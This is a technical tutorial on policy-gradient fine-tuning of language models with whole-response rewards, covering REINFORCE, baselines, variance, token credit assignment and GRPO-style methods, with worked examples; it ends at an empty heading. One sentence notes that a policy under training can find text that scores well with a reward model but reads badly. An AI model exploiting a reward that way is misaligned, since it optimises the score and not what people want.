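# Policy gradients with sequence-level rewards for language models: advantage weighting, variance and credit assignment

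## How does one reward for a whole response change each token's probability?

Policy-gradient fine-tuning trains a language model on scores instead of examples. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring program gives each response a single number, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers use the method to fit chat assistants to human preferences and to train reasoning models on mathematics and code, where software can check the answer. The main difficulty is that the model writes one token at a time but receives only one score for the whole response.

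### From next tokens to whole responses

A token is a word or a fragment of a word. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, the network outputs a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the sampler draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. This repeats until the sampler draws an end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a length limit.

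In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning from rewards, a rule that assigns probabilities to choices is a policy. Here the policy is the language model itself, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters. The probability of a complete response $y$ of $T$ tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on what came before, so its logarithm is a sum:

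$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Sampling is slow because each token can be generated only after the previous one. Scoring a finished response is much faster because a single pass through the network gives the probabilities of all its tokens (Han and Hu, 2026, *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*).

### Where the reward comes from

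The reward $R(x,y)$ is a single number for a prompt $x$ and a complete response $y$. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons between responses to score new ones. For tasks with checkable answers, it comes from a verifier, a program that compares the final answer with the known solution or runs the code against tests, and typically returns 1 or 0. The training algorithm is the same in both cases.

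A reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy under training can find text that scores well and reads badly. The usual guard is a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, of his course on post-training, charges it token by token, as the gap between the token's log-probability under the current policy and under the reference. Summed over the response and subtracted from the score $r(x,y)$, it gives the reward that training maximises:

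$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Before scaling by $\beta$, the penalty's average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, so it is called the KL penalty. Verifiers give the model less to exploit, and many training runs for reasoning models omit the penalty.

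### The REINFORCE gradient

Training aims to raise the expected reward, the average over prompts and over the responses that the policy would write. For a single prompt this is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$$

The sum runs over every possible response, which is too many to enumerate. We can estimate $J$ by sampling, but gradient ascent needs the derivative of $J$ with respect to $\theta$, and the distribution that generates the samples depends on $\theta$. Holding $R$ fixed for now, differentiating gives $\sum_y \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$. We can't sample from $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta$ because it is not a probability distribution.

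The way out is the log-derivative trick. Because the derivative of $\log f$ is the derivative of $f$ divided by $f$, it follows that $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. Substituting this puts $\pi_\theta$ back in front as a weight, and a sum weighted by $\pi_\theta$ is an expectation over sampled responses:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

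This is the REINFORCE gradient. We estimate it by sampling responses, multiplying each response's log-probability gradient by its reward, and averaging. The reward enters only as a number, so we don't need to differentiate through the reward model, the unit tests or the human judge. In the second form of the equation, the same $R(x,y)$ multiplies the log-probability gradient of every token in the response, regardless of what that token contributed.

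The derivation can treat $R$ as a fixed number even when it includes a KL penalty, which depends on $\theta$. The extra term this dependence produces is a constant times the expected log-probability gradient, which is zero.

Raw rewards make poor weights. If a verifier returns only 1 and 0, the update pushes correct responses up and ignores the wrong ones. If a reward model happens to give every response a score between 5 and 7, the update pushes all of them up, the worst included. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline $b$, an estimate of the reward to expect for that prompt, which leaves the gradient correct on average so long as $b$ does not depend on the response it is weighing. The remainder is the sequence-level advantage:

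$$A=R(x,y)-b$$

A positive advantage raises the response's probability, a negative one lowers it, and zero leaves it unchanged. The advantage can be positive even when the reward is negative, and vice versa. *RLP* (2025), which brings reinforcement learning into pretraining, gives an example with four sampled chains of thought, each with probability 0.25, and rewards of −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30. All four did harm, but the last did the least, so its advantage is +0.33, and its probability rises to 0.293 while that of the first falls to 0.210. If the raw rewards were used as weights, the update would push against all four.

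### One short response through an update

In code the whole method takes a few lines. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, presents every loss function in that lecture as a variation on this pattern:

```
responses  = sample(policy, prompt, n=G)           # G complete responses
rewards    = score(prompt, responses)              # one number per response
advantages = rewards - rewards.mean()              # constants, no gradient

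token_logp = log_probs(policy, prompt, responses)  # one number per token
seq_logp   = (token_logp * response_mask).sum(dim=1)
loss       = -(advantages * seq_logp).mean()
loss.backward()                                    # computes the gradient
```

The mask removes the prompt and any padding, since the model did not choose those tokens. The minus sign is needed because optimisers minimise. The value of `loss` carries little information, because `loss` is constructed only to have the right gradient at the current parameters.

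What that gradient does to a single token follows from the softmax. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) gives the derivative of a token's negative log-probability with respect to the logits; with the sign turned round and the advantage as weight, an update with step size $\eta$ changes the logit of each vocabulary token $v$ by

$$\Delta z_v=\eta A\,\big(\mathbb{1}[v=y_t]-\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

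Here $\mathbb{1}[v=y_t]$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for all others. When $A$ is positive, the sampled token's logit rises, and every other token's logit falls in proportion to its own probability.

Suppose a toy policy is given the prompt "What is 7 + 5?". It starts its response with "It's" (probability 0.60), "About" (0.30) or "Maybe" (0.10). After "It's", it writes "12" (0.50), "13" (0.40) or "11" (0.10) and stops. It samples two responses, "It's 12" with reward 1 and "It's 13" with reward 0. The mean reward is 0.5, so their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. With a step size of 1, applied directly to the logits, the first response changes the logits of the opening words by +0.20, −0.15 and −0.05, and those of the three numbers by +0.25, −0.20 and −0.05. This update alone raises the probability of the whole response "It's 12" from 0.30 to 0.41. If the same response had an advantage of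 −0.5, each of those logit changes would have the opposite sign.

| Token | Before | After "It's 12" alone (+0.5) | After "It's 13" alone (−0.5) | After both, averaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "It's" | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| "12" after "It's" | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| "13" after "It's" | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The opening word has nothing to do with the arithmetic, and still the correct response promotes it and the wrong response demotes it. That is uniform credit at work. In the averaged update the two pushes on "It's" cancel exactly, and only the choice between the numbers is left. The cancellation depended on luck, though. If the wrong response had been "About 13", the update would have raised "It's" and lowered "About" for no good reason, and only further samples would have undone the error. (In a real network the logits also share parameters, so a push on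 one token in one context shifts probabilities in others.)

### Weighting every example by one

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the standard way to teach a model from demonstrations, uses nearly the same formula as the policy gradient. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the two gradients for whole responses. Both average the log-probability gradient of a complete response, but SFT takes the response from a dataset of expert answers and uses no reward. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats SFT as a special case of the policy gradient with a fixed dataset and an advantage of 1, and *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) adds that every token of the teacher's text then counts as equally good. SFT therefore also gives uniform credit, but this does less harm when somebody has vetted the whole text than when the model samples a response that may be right in nine steps and wrong in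 the tenth.

SFT gives an example the model has already mastered the same coefficient as one it cannot solve. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) criticizes this and proposes subtracting the model's current success rate as a baseline, so a question the model answers correctly 90% of the time would have a weight of 0.1. The paper is right about the coefficient but overstates how much training is wasted on mastered examples. By the softmax formula above, the change in the logits shrinks towards zero as the probability of the demonstrated token approaches 1, so a fully mastered example hardly changes the model even with a weight of 1.

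Rejection sampling falls between SFT and the policy gradient. It samples many responses, keeps those with the highest reward, and fine-tunes on them as if they were demonstrations, so the kept responses have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0. If the reward is a verifier's 1 or 0 and the samples are fresh from the current model, the first step follows the REINFORCE gradient without a baseline, up to a scale factor. Weighting by advantage would instead make the discarded responses negative examples, as it did with "It's 13", where most of the lost probability went to the correct answer. Rejection sampling is still used alongside reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the recipe for DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, which uses rejection sampling between two rounds of reinforcement learning to build a dataset of about 800,000 examples.

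### One action or many

There are two ways to describe generation as a decision problem. One treats the complete response as a single action. Given a prompt, the policy selects one of all possible responses and receives a reward. In reinforcement learning, a problem with a single decision is called a bandit problem.

The other treats each token as an action and the text so far as the state, which makes generation a Markov decision process, the usual model of sequential choice. In Han and Hu's formulation, the initial state is the prompt, and each action deterministically appends its token to the state. The reward is zero at every step until the end-of-sequence token, which receives the full $R(x,y)$. Rewards are not discounted, meaning that later rewards are not valued less, because the score applies to the finished text and there is no reason to give early tokens a smaller share of it.

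Both descriptions give the same expected reward. They also give the same REINFORCE gradient, because the response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian et al., 2024) argues that the token-level description is unnecessary for RLHF because the transitions are deterministic. Appending a token is indeed deterministic, but this does not settle how much a token-level description could help. The policy still samples the later tokens at random, so the same half-written response can end in success or failure.

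The token-level description is useful because it can ask how well a response is going before it ends. The value function answers that question. It is the expected final reward given the prompt and the tokens written so far:

$$V(x,y_{<t})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\mid x,y_{<t}\big]$$

The token-level advantage is the change in value that one token brings about:

$$A_t=V(x,y_{\le t})-V(x,y_{<t})$$

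with the value of a finished response equal to its actual reward. Added up over the response, the intermediate values cancel, and what remains is $\sum_t A_t=R(x,y)-V(x)$. That is the sequence-level advantage with the expected reward for the prompt as its baseline. Uniform credit thus gives every token the total, where a perfect value function would give each token its own part.

In the toy example, suppose the policy has an even chance of answering correctly whichever word it opens with. The value is 0.5 both before and after the first token, so "It's" has an advantage of 0. Writing "12" raises the value from 0.5 to 1, an advantage of +0.5, and writing "13" lowers it to 0, an advantage of −0.5. With these weights, neither update would have changed the opening word's probability. The average gradient is the same under both schemes, but a language model's value function is unknown and has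 to be estimated.

### From connectionist networks to language models

Williams (1992) introduced this method in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, which describes a class of learning rules for neural networks with random units and shows that their weight changes follow the gradient of expected reward. The name REINFORCE stands for the form of the rule, "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The three factors are now called the learning rate, the reward minus a baseline, and the log-probability gradient.

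Researchers began applying REINFORCE to text generation in the mid-2010s. Networks were then trained to predict the next word of a correct text. At test time, however, they had to continue their own output, where errors accumulate, and researchers scored them with whole-sentence measures such as BLEU, which counts the overlap between a machine translation and a human one. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato et al., 2015) used REINFORCE to address this mismatch, with a reward only at the end of the sequence. Its algorithm, MIXER, combined REINFORCE with ordinary next-word training. A follow-up described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) added a critic, a second network that learns to predict the value of each token.

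Critics then became standard. Lambert traces much of today's RLHF vocabulary, including reward models and KL distances, to the 2019 paper *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. The recipe that spread with OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT optimised the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy and uses a critic to give each token its own advantage. This setup keeps up to four networks in memory: the policy, the critic, the reference policy and the reward model. Lambert estimates that their weights alone take about 56 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model.

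Since 2024 the field has largely gone back to methods without a critic. *Back to Basics* argued for REINFORCE and for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which samples several responses to a prompt and uses the mean reward of the others as the baseline for each. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper the same year and later used for DeepSeek-R1, keeps PPO's limit on the size of updates but also compares each response with its group. GRPO still needs an estimated reward model unless a verifier supplies the score, although *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as not needing one. GRPO never uses a critic, so, as in RLOO, one advantage again weights every token of the response.

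## Why is the gradient noisy, and why more so for long responses?

When every token in a response gets the same advantage, as in RLOO and GRPO, the gradient estimate is correct on average, but the estimate from a single response can be far off. Much of the error comes from tokens that had little or no effect on the reward, and long responses usually contain more of them.

### Measuring the noise

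Write $\hat g$ for a gradient estimate computed from sampled responses. Its variance is the expected squared distance from its mean:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g-\mathbb{E}\hat g\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g\rVert^2-\lVert \mathbb{E}\hat g\rVert^2$$

*VL Norm* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2025) and *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) both use this definition. It sums the variances of the gradient's coordinates, one per parameter. For an unbiased estimate, $\mathbb{E}\hat g$ is the true gradient.

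Averaging over $n$ independent responses divides the variance by $n$ without changing the true gradient. The number of responses needed therefore depends on the ratio of the variance (the noise power) to the squared length of the true gradient (the signal power). If the ratio is 100, averaging over 100 responses makes the noise power equal to the signal power.

The estimate from one response is

$$\hat g=(R-b)\,S,\qquad S=\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t,\qquad s_t=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

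### A response of 1,001 coin flips

Suppose a response consists of 1,001 independent tokens. Each has its own logit and is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The reward is 1 if the first token is 1 and 0 otherwise, so the other 1,000 tokens don't affect it.

For a binary token with a single logit and probability $p$ of being 1, the gradient of the log-probability is $1-p$ when the token is 1 and $-p$ when it is 0. Here $p=1/2$, so the gradient is +1/2 or −1/2. The expected reward is the probability that the first token is 1, and its derivative with respect to that token's logit is $p(1-p)=1/4$. The true gradient is therefore 1/4 in the first coordinate and 0 in the others, and its squared length is 0.0625.

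Half of all responses have reward 0 and, without a baseline, produce no update. The other half have reward 1 and move each of the 1,001 logits up or down by 1/2, so the update has a squared length of 1,001/4 = 250.25. The average squared length over all responses is therefore 125.125. Subtracting the squared length of the average update, 0.0625, leaves a variance of about 125.

With a baseline of 1/2, the weight is +1/2 or −1/2, and every coordinate of the estimate is +1/4 or −1/4. In the first coordinate, the weight and the log-probability gradient always have the same sign, so their product is always +1/4, the true value. In each of the other 1,000 coordinates, the signs agree half the time, so the product averages zero but has a variance of 1/16. The total variance is therefore 62.5.

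Exact token advantages would be +1/2 or −1/2 for the first token and 0 for the rest. Every response then yields the true gradient.

| Weight on each token | Variance at the first token | Variance at the other 1,000 | Total | Responses until noise power equals signal power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward, no baseline | 0.0625 | 125 | 125.06 | 2,001 |
| Reward minus 1/2 | 0 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 1,000 |
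| Exact token advantage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A perfect estimate of the expected reward only halves the noise here. The remaining half is due to uniform credit.

### Where the variance comes from

Real training has two further sources of noise that the example leaves out: the choice of prompts and errors in the reward.

**Choice of prompt.** A batch contains only some of the training prompts, and different prompts pull the parameters in different directions. Let $g(x)$ be the true gradient for prompt $x$. The law of total variance splits the variance into an average within prompts and a spread between them:

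$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat g)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}(\hat g\mid x)\big]+\operatorname{Var}_x\big(g(x)\big)$$

Adding prompts to a batch shrinks both terms of the variance, while sampling more responses per prompt shrinks only the within-prompt term. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) points out that if the baseline is the group's mean reward, a prompt whose responses all receive the same score yields a gradient of exactly zero. With eight responses per prompt, a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time gives eight failures in 92% of cases. At a success rate of 50%, all eight responses receive the same score in fewer than 1% of cases.

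**Reward offset.** Let the offset $c=V(x)-b$ be the gap between the prompt's expected reward and the baseline. In the coin-flip example, $\lVert S\rVert^2$ is 250.25 for every response, so the offset adds exactly $250.25\,c^2$ to the variance. With no baseline, $c$ is 1/2 and the offset adds 62.56, which is the whole difference between the first two rows of the table. Adding 5 to every reward would leave the differences between responses' rewards unchanged, but it would raise the variance without a baseline to about 7,600. When $\lVert S\rVert^2$ differs between responses, the expected reward may not be the best baseline, as a later section discusses.

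**Reward noise.** The same response can get different scores if the judge is a language model or if a test sometimes fails at random. An independent error with variance $\sigma^2$ in the reward adds $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert S\rVert^2$ to the gradient's variance. In the example, an error with a standard deviation of only 0.1 adds 2.5, because the error also multiplies the gradient of every token. No baseline can remove this term, because the error is unpredictable.

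The remaining 62.5 would be there even with a perfect judge, a single prompt and the right baseline, because the update applied a weight that was correct for one token to 1,000 others.

### Every token receives the others' credit

The token-level advantages of a response, as shown earlier, add up to its reward minus the prompt's value:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_t=R(x,y)-V(x)$$

The advantages are also uncorrelated. The value before a token is the average of the values after it, taken over all the tokens the policy might write next. So the next advantage averages zero whatever the text so far: $\mathbb{E}[A_t\mid x,y_{<t}]=0$. Now take an earlier token $k<t$. Once we fix the text before $t$, $A_k$ is a known number, and

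$$\mathbb{E}[A_kA_t\mid x]=\mathbb{E}\big[A_k\,\mathbb{E}[A_t\mid x,y_{<t}]\,\big|\,x\big]=0$$

The variances of uncorrelated quantities add up, hence

$$\operatorname{Var}(R\mid x)=\sum_t\mathbb{E}[A_t^2\mid x]$$

This holds even if the tokens are not independent. Li (2026), in *The Variance of Thought*, derives the same identity by applying the law of total variance at each token. With a deterministic scorer, all the variation in reward therefore comes from the policy's choices. Li uses the term "critical forks" for the points where a choice contributes a lot of that variation.

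One of Li's examples is a chain of steps that must all be right. Suppose there are three steps and the policy gets each one right with probability 0.8. The chance of success is 0.512 at the start, 0.64 after one correct step, 0.8 after two and 1 after three, but it drops to 0 after any mistake.

| Response | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum, the uniform weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All correct | +0.128 | +0.160 | +0.200 | +0.488 |
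| Mistake at step 1 | −0.512 | 0 | 0 | −0.512 |
| Mistake at step 2 | +0.128 | −0.640 | 0 | −0.512 |
| Mistake at step 3 | +0.128 | +0.160 | −0.800 | −0.512 |

Uniform credit gives every step in a row the number in the last column. When the mistake comes at step 2, the correct first step had raised the chance of success, and the update still pushes it down with a weight of −0.512. (The average squared advantages of the three steps are 0.066, 0.082 and 0.102. They add up to 0.250, the variance of the reward.)

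In general, the contribution of token $t$ to the gradient under uniform credit is

$$(R-V(x))\,s_t=A_t\,s_t+\Big(\sum_{k\neq t}A_k\Big)s_t$$

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) write the gradient in this form in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* and call the effect reward aliasing. They assume that the advantage can be split into token contributions, but this assumption is unnecessary because the value function provides such a split.

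The credit from other tokens has a past and a future part. Tokens before $t$ contribute $V(x,y_{<t})-V(x)$, and tokens after $t$ contribute $R-V(x,y_{\le t})$. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and *Trajectory-wise Control Variates for Variance Reduction in Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) make a similar split for reinforcement learning in general, dividing the gradient's variance at each step into randomness before the state, at the action and after it. In the coin-flip example the decisive token comes first, so only the past part adds noise to the later tokens. If the decisive token came last, only the future part would add noise to the idle tokens, and the total would again be 62.5. A baseline that depends on the text so far can subtract the past part but not the future part, which depends on later tokens.

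### Why uniform credit is still right on average

The unwanted credit has an expected effect of zero, for a different reason on each side of the token.

For an earlier token $k<t$, fix the text before $t$. Then $A_k$ is a constant, and the log-probability gradient of the next token averages zero, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens always sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}[s_t\mid x,y_{<t}]=\sum_v\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

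For a later token $k>t$, fix the text before $k$. Now $s_t$ is a constant, and $A_k$ averages zero. All the cross terms drop out, and

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-V(x))\,s_t\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[A_t\,s_t\big]$$

If the choice of token at step $t$ has no effect on the reward, $A_t$ is 0 whichever token the policy samples, so the expected update is zero. In the chain, a response with a correct first step succeeds 64% of the time, so the uniform weight on that step averages 0.64 × 0.488 − 0.36 × 0.512 = 0.128, which equals the step's advantage.

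Giving every token in a response the same credit makes the probability of filler drift at random until there are enough samples, but it doesn't systematically raise it. Descriptions of the problem often omit this. Mishra and colleagues, for example, write that every token in a successful response, "including irrelevant preamble and filler", is reinforced equally. That is true of a single response, but the same filler also appears in failed responses, where it is discouraged, and over many samples these updates cancel.

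After 100 responses in the coin-flip example, the gradient estimate for each idle logit has a typical error of 0.025, a tenth of the true gradient's length of 0.25. But there are 1,000 idle logits, and together their errors form a vector of length 0.79, about three times as long as the true gradient.

Unequal token weights can reduce this noise, but they generally also change the average gradient unless they follow the true advantages. Lafuente-Mercado (2026) proposes such weights in *ARCA* and accepts that they introduce bias relative to uniform credit in exchange for lower variance.

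### Reward-to-go gives no help here

Reinforcement learning has a standard way to stop crediting actions for things that happened before them. Instead of the total reward, it weights each action by its reward-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step onwards:

$$G_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}r_k$$

In a video game that awards points throughout, this removes the points scored before each action from that action's weight. A sequence-level reward arrives only at the end, so $G_1=G_2=\dots=G_T=R$ and nothing is removed. The variance in the coin-flip example stays at 62.5. Earlier tokens still affect the weight on later ones, because the final reward depends on them.

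Mishra and colleagues prove that GRPO gives every token in a response the same weight. Their derivation relies on the terminal reward, but the result also requires a single baseline for all positions. Subtracting $V(x,y_{<t})$, the value of the text so far, from the same $R$ would give different tokens different weights.

A small exception is a KL penalty applied to each token. It is a reward at every step, so reward-to-go drops the penalties for tokens already written.

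### Uncertain tokens matter more than length

In the coin-flip example, every token is as uncertain as a binary token can be. Language models often put nearly all the probability on one next token, for instance when they finish a word or close a bracket. Suppose instead that each of the 1,000 idle tokens is 1 with probability 0.99, and the first token is still 1 with probability 1/2.

An idle token's log-probability gradient is now +0.01 in 99% of cases and −0.99 in the remaining 1%. Its mean square is $p(1-p)=0.0099$, down from 0.25. With the baseline at 1/2, the variance is

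$$1{,}000\times\tfrac14\times0.0099\approx2.5$$

The response length and the reward are unchanged, but the noise has fallen from 62.5 to 2.5. About 40 responses are now enough to bring noise power down to signal power, down from 1,000. At this level of certainty, a response would need about 25,000 tokens to produce as much noise as 1,000 coin flips. Nearly all of the 2.5 comes from the ten or so surprising tokens per response that turn out to be 0.

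For a full vocabulary, *The Optimal Token Baseline* gives the squared length of the log-probability gradient with respect to the logits:

$$\lVert\delta_t\rVert^2=1-2\,\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2$$

It approaches 0 as the sampled token's probability approaches 1. Averaged over the tokens the policy might sample, it equals $1-\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2$, a common measure of how spread out a distribution is. (The binary example has one logit per token instead of two and gives half this value.) The paper uses the expression as an easily computed stand-in for the gradient with respect to all parameters, assuming the two are proportional.

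Responses of equal length can differ a good deal by this measure. The same paper tracks the running total of squared token gradients for several responses to one prompt. Of the four it highlights, one had the highest total after 100 tokens and the lowest after 600. Length can't explain these differences, because the four responses were compared at the same number of tokens each time.

The spread of the distribution also limits how much credit a token should get. *The Variance of Thought* proves that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the average squared advantage at a position is at most $1-\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2$, and that a token sampled with probability $\pi$ has an advantage of at most $1-\pi$ in absolute value. So a token sampled with 99% probability, which adds little noise to the gradient, can also shift the expected reward by at most 0.01.

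But a token can be uncertain without affecting the reward. A policy may be uncertain between two phrasings of the same idea, for instance, when both would earn the same reward. Such tokens are like the idle coin flips in the example, adding only noise to the gradient. A token's uncertainty therefore indicates how much noise it can add, but not how much of the reward it earned.

### Does the variance grow in proportion to length?

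Several papers state that the gradient's variance grows with response length. *The Optimal Token Baseline* compares the build-up of noise to a random walk, whose variance grows with the number of steps. According to He and colleagues, the variance is $V\cdot L$, where $L$ is the response's length and $V$ is a constant per token. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give it as $\mathcal{O}(T\cdot\operatorname{Var}[R])$ in *BOOSTAPR*, a method for training models to repair software.

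The random-walk comparison is sound for $S$, the sum of the token gradients before any reward multiplies it. Each $s_t$ averages zero given the text before it, so the cross terms vanish by the argument used above for advantages, and

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert S\rVert^2=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\lVert s_t\rVert^2$$

This is exact, and the tokens need not be independent. If the typical squared token gradient stays the same throughout a response, the variance of $S$ grows in proportion to length. But the gradient estimate is $S$ multiplied by the advantage $A=R-V(x)$, and its expected squared length is

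$$\mathbb{E}\big[A^2\lVert S\rVert^2\big]=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\big[A^2\lVert s_t\rVert^2\big]+\sum_{j\neq t}\mathbb{E}\big[A^2\,s_j\cdot s_t\big]$$

The last sum need not be zero, because the reward can depend on several tokens at once. Suppose ten binary tokens share one logit, each is 1 with probability 1/2, and the reward is 1 only if all ten are 1. In every success, the ten token gradients point the same way, so their sum $S$ is 5 and its square is 25. The variance is then about 25 times the variance of the reward, whereas adding up the tokens separately would give 2.5 times. With $T$ tokens, the multiple is about $T^2/4$. Tokens in a language model also share parameters, though not a single logit, and a proof in which every step must hold has this kind of reward.

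In some cases, the gradient's variance does not grow with response length. If the tokens have separate logits again and the reward is the share of 1s in the response, the reward's variance shrinks as $1/(4T)$, and the gradient's variance stays near 1/16 at any length. Linear growth requires a reward whose spread does not shrink as responses get longer, such as a verifier's 1 or 0.

The proposition in *BOOSTAPR* is wrong as stated. Its estimator has no baseline, and its proof bounds a term that contains $R^2$, but the result has $\operatorname{Var}[R]$ instead. If the reward is always 1, its variance is zero, so the proposition implies that the gradient's variance is also zero, but in the coin-flip example it would be 250.25. Subtracting the expected reward fixes most of this. The paper also assumes "approximate independence across time steps", which the sum of token gradients does not need.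 The proof does need the squared weight to be roughly unrelated to $\lVert S\rVert^2$, but it does not mention this.

He and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore the covariance between token gradients and assume that every token contributes the same variance. To test the result, they sampled 128 responses to one mathematics question from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and computed each response's gradient in the query, key and value matrices of the last layer. They treated the mean of the 128 gradients as the true gradient and found that the squared distance from it rose in proportion to response length. An appendix gives further examples.

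That is reasonable support for the approximation in one layer of one model, but a plot of distance against length can mix the effect of length with the effect of the advantage. If the model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, a correct response has an advantage of +0.2 and a wrong one has −0.8, so the squared weight on a wrong response is 16 times as large. When wrong answers tend to be longer, distance would rise with length even if token gradients did not accumulate.

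*Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) avoids this complication because it uses the norm of a response's gradient as the reward. It gives the gradient norm as $\mathcal{O}(1/\sqrt{T})$ and checks this rate by binning training completions by length. A gradient averaged over tokens would follow this rate if the squared norm of the sum grew in proportion to $T$. The check therefore tests only $S$, for which theory already predicts linear growth when token uncertainty is steady, and does not test the reward-weighted estimate.

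Higher variance does not always worsen the noise-to-signal ratio. In the coin-flip example, the true gradient stays at 1/4 however many idle tokens follow, so every extra token makes the ratio worse. But if all the tokens share one logit and the reward is 1 when most of them are 1, the squared true gradient also grows in proportion to length, and the ratio settles at about 0.57. A long derivation in which every line affects the answer may therefore have a better ratio than a short answer surrounded by irrelevant text. A later section examines the evidence on how much the noise harms actual training runs.

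## What can be subtracted from the reward without biasing the gradient?

The baseline of 1/2 in the coin-flip example left the average gradient unchanged because it did not depend on the response being scored. Baselines used in practice differ in how closely they predict the reward and how much extra sampling they need.

### Why an independent baseline leaves the average unchanged

The baseline contributes $-bS$ to the gradient estimate $(R-b)S$, where $S$ is again the log-probability gradient of the whole response. If $b$ and $y$ are independent given the prompt, the expectation of their product splits into two factors, and the second factor is zero:

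$$\mathbb{E}[bS\mid x]=\mathbb{E}[b\mid x]\;\mathbb{E}[S\mid x]=\mathbb{E}[b\mid x]\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}[b\mid x]\;\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The baseline may be random or depend on the prompt, the model's parameters or anything that happened earlier in training. Han and Hu point out that it may also use the other responses to the same prompt, because the sampler draws each response independently. They also show that this argument fails once training clips importance ratios; a later section covers clipping.

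Now let the baseline depend on the response. The log-derivative trick turns its contribution back into a gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}[b(y)\,S\mid x]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[b(y)]$$

Here $b(y)$ is a fixed function, and only the probabilities of the responses change with $\theta$. Training therefore maximises the expected value of $R-b(y)$, so the baseline acts as a penalty. A baseline of 0.001 per token in the response would train the model to write shorter responses. A baseline equal to the response's own reward would make the gradient zero.

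Subtracting the best reward in the group also biases the gradient, though this is harder to spot. If rewards are 1 or 0, correct responses get an advantage of 0, and wrong ones get −1 if the group contains a correct response and 0 otherwise. For response $i$ the advantage is $-(1-R_i)M_i$, where $M_i$ is 1 if any other response is correct and 0 otherwise. $M_i$ is independent of response $i$, so for a prompt with success rate $p$ and $G$ responses, the average gradient is the true one multiplied by $1-(1-p)^{G-1}$. With four responses per prompt, that factor is 0.875 at a success rate of 50% and 0.03 at 1%. The average gradient for each prompt still points in the right direction, but it is much too small for hard prompts.

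A baseline that is independent of the whole response doesn't bias the gradient, but this condition is stricter than necessary. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Sheng and Zheng, 2025) assumes it for its analysis and lists PPO and GRPO as methods that violate it. But by the earlier argument about credit from past tokens, a baseline for one token can depend on the text before that token without biasing the gradient. GRPO's group mean also includes the response's own reward, but this matters very little.

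### One number for every prompt

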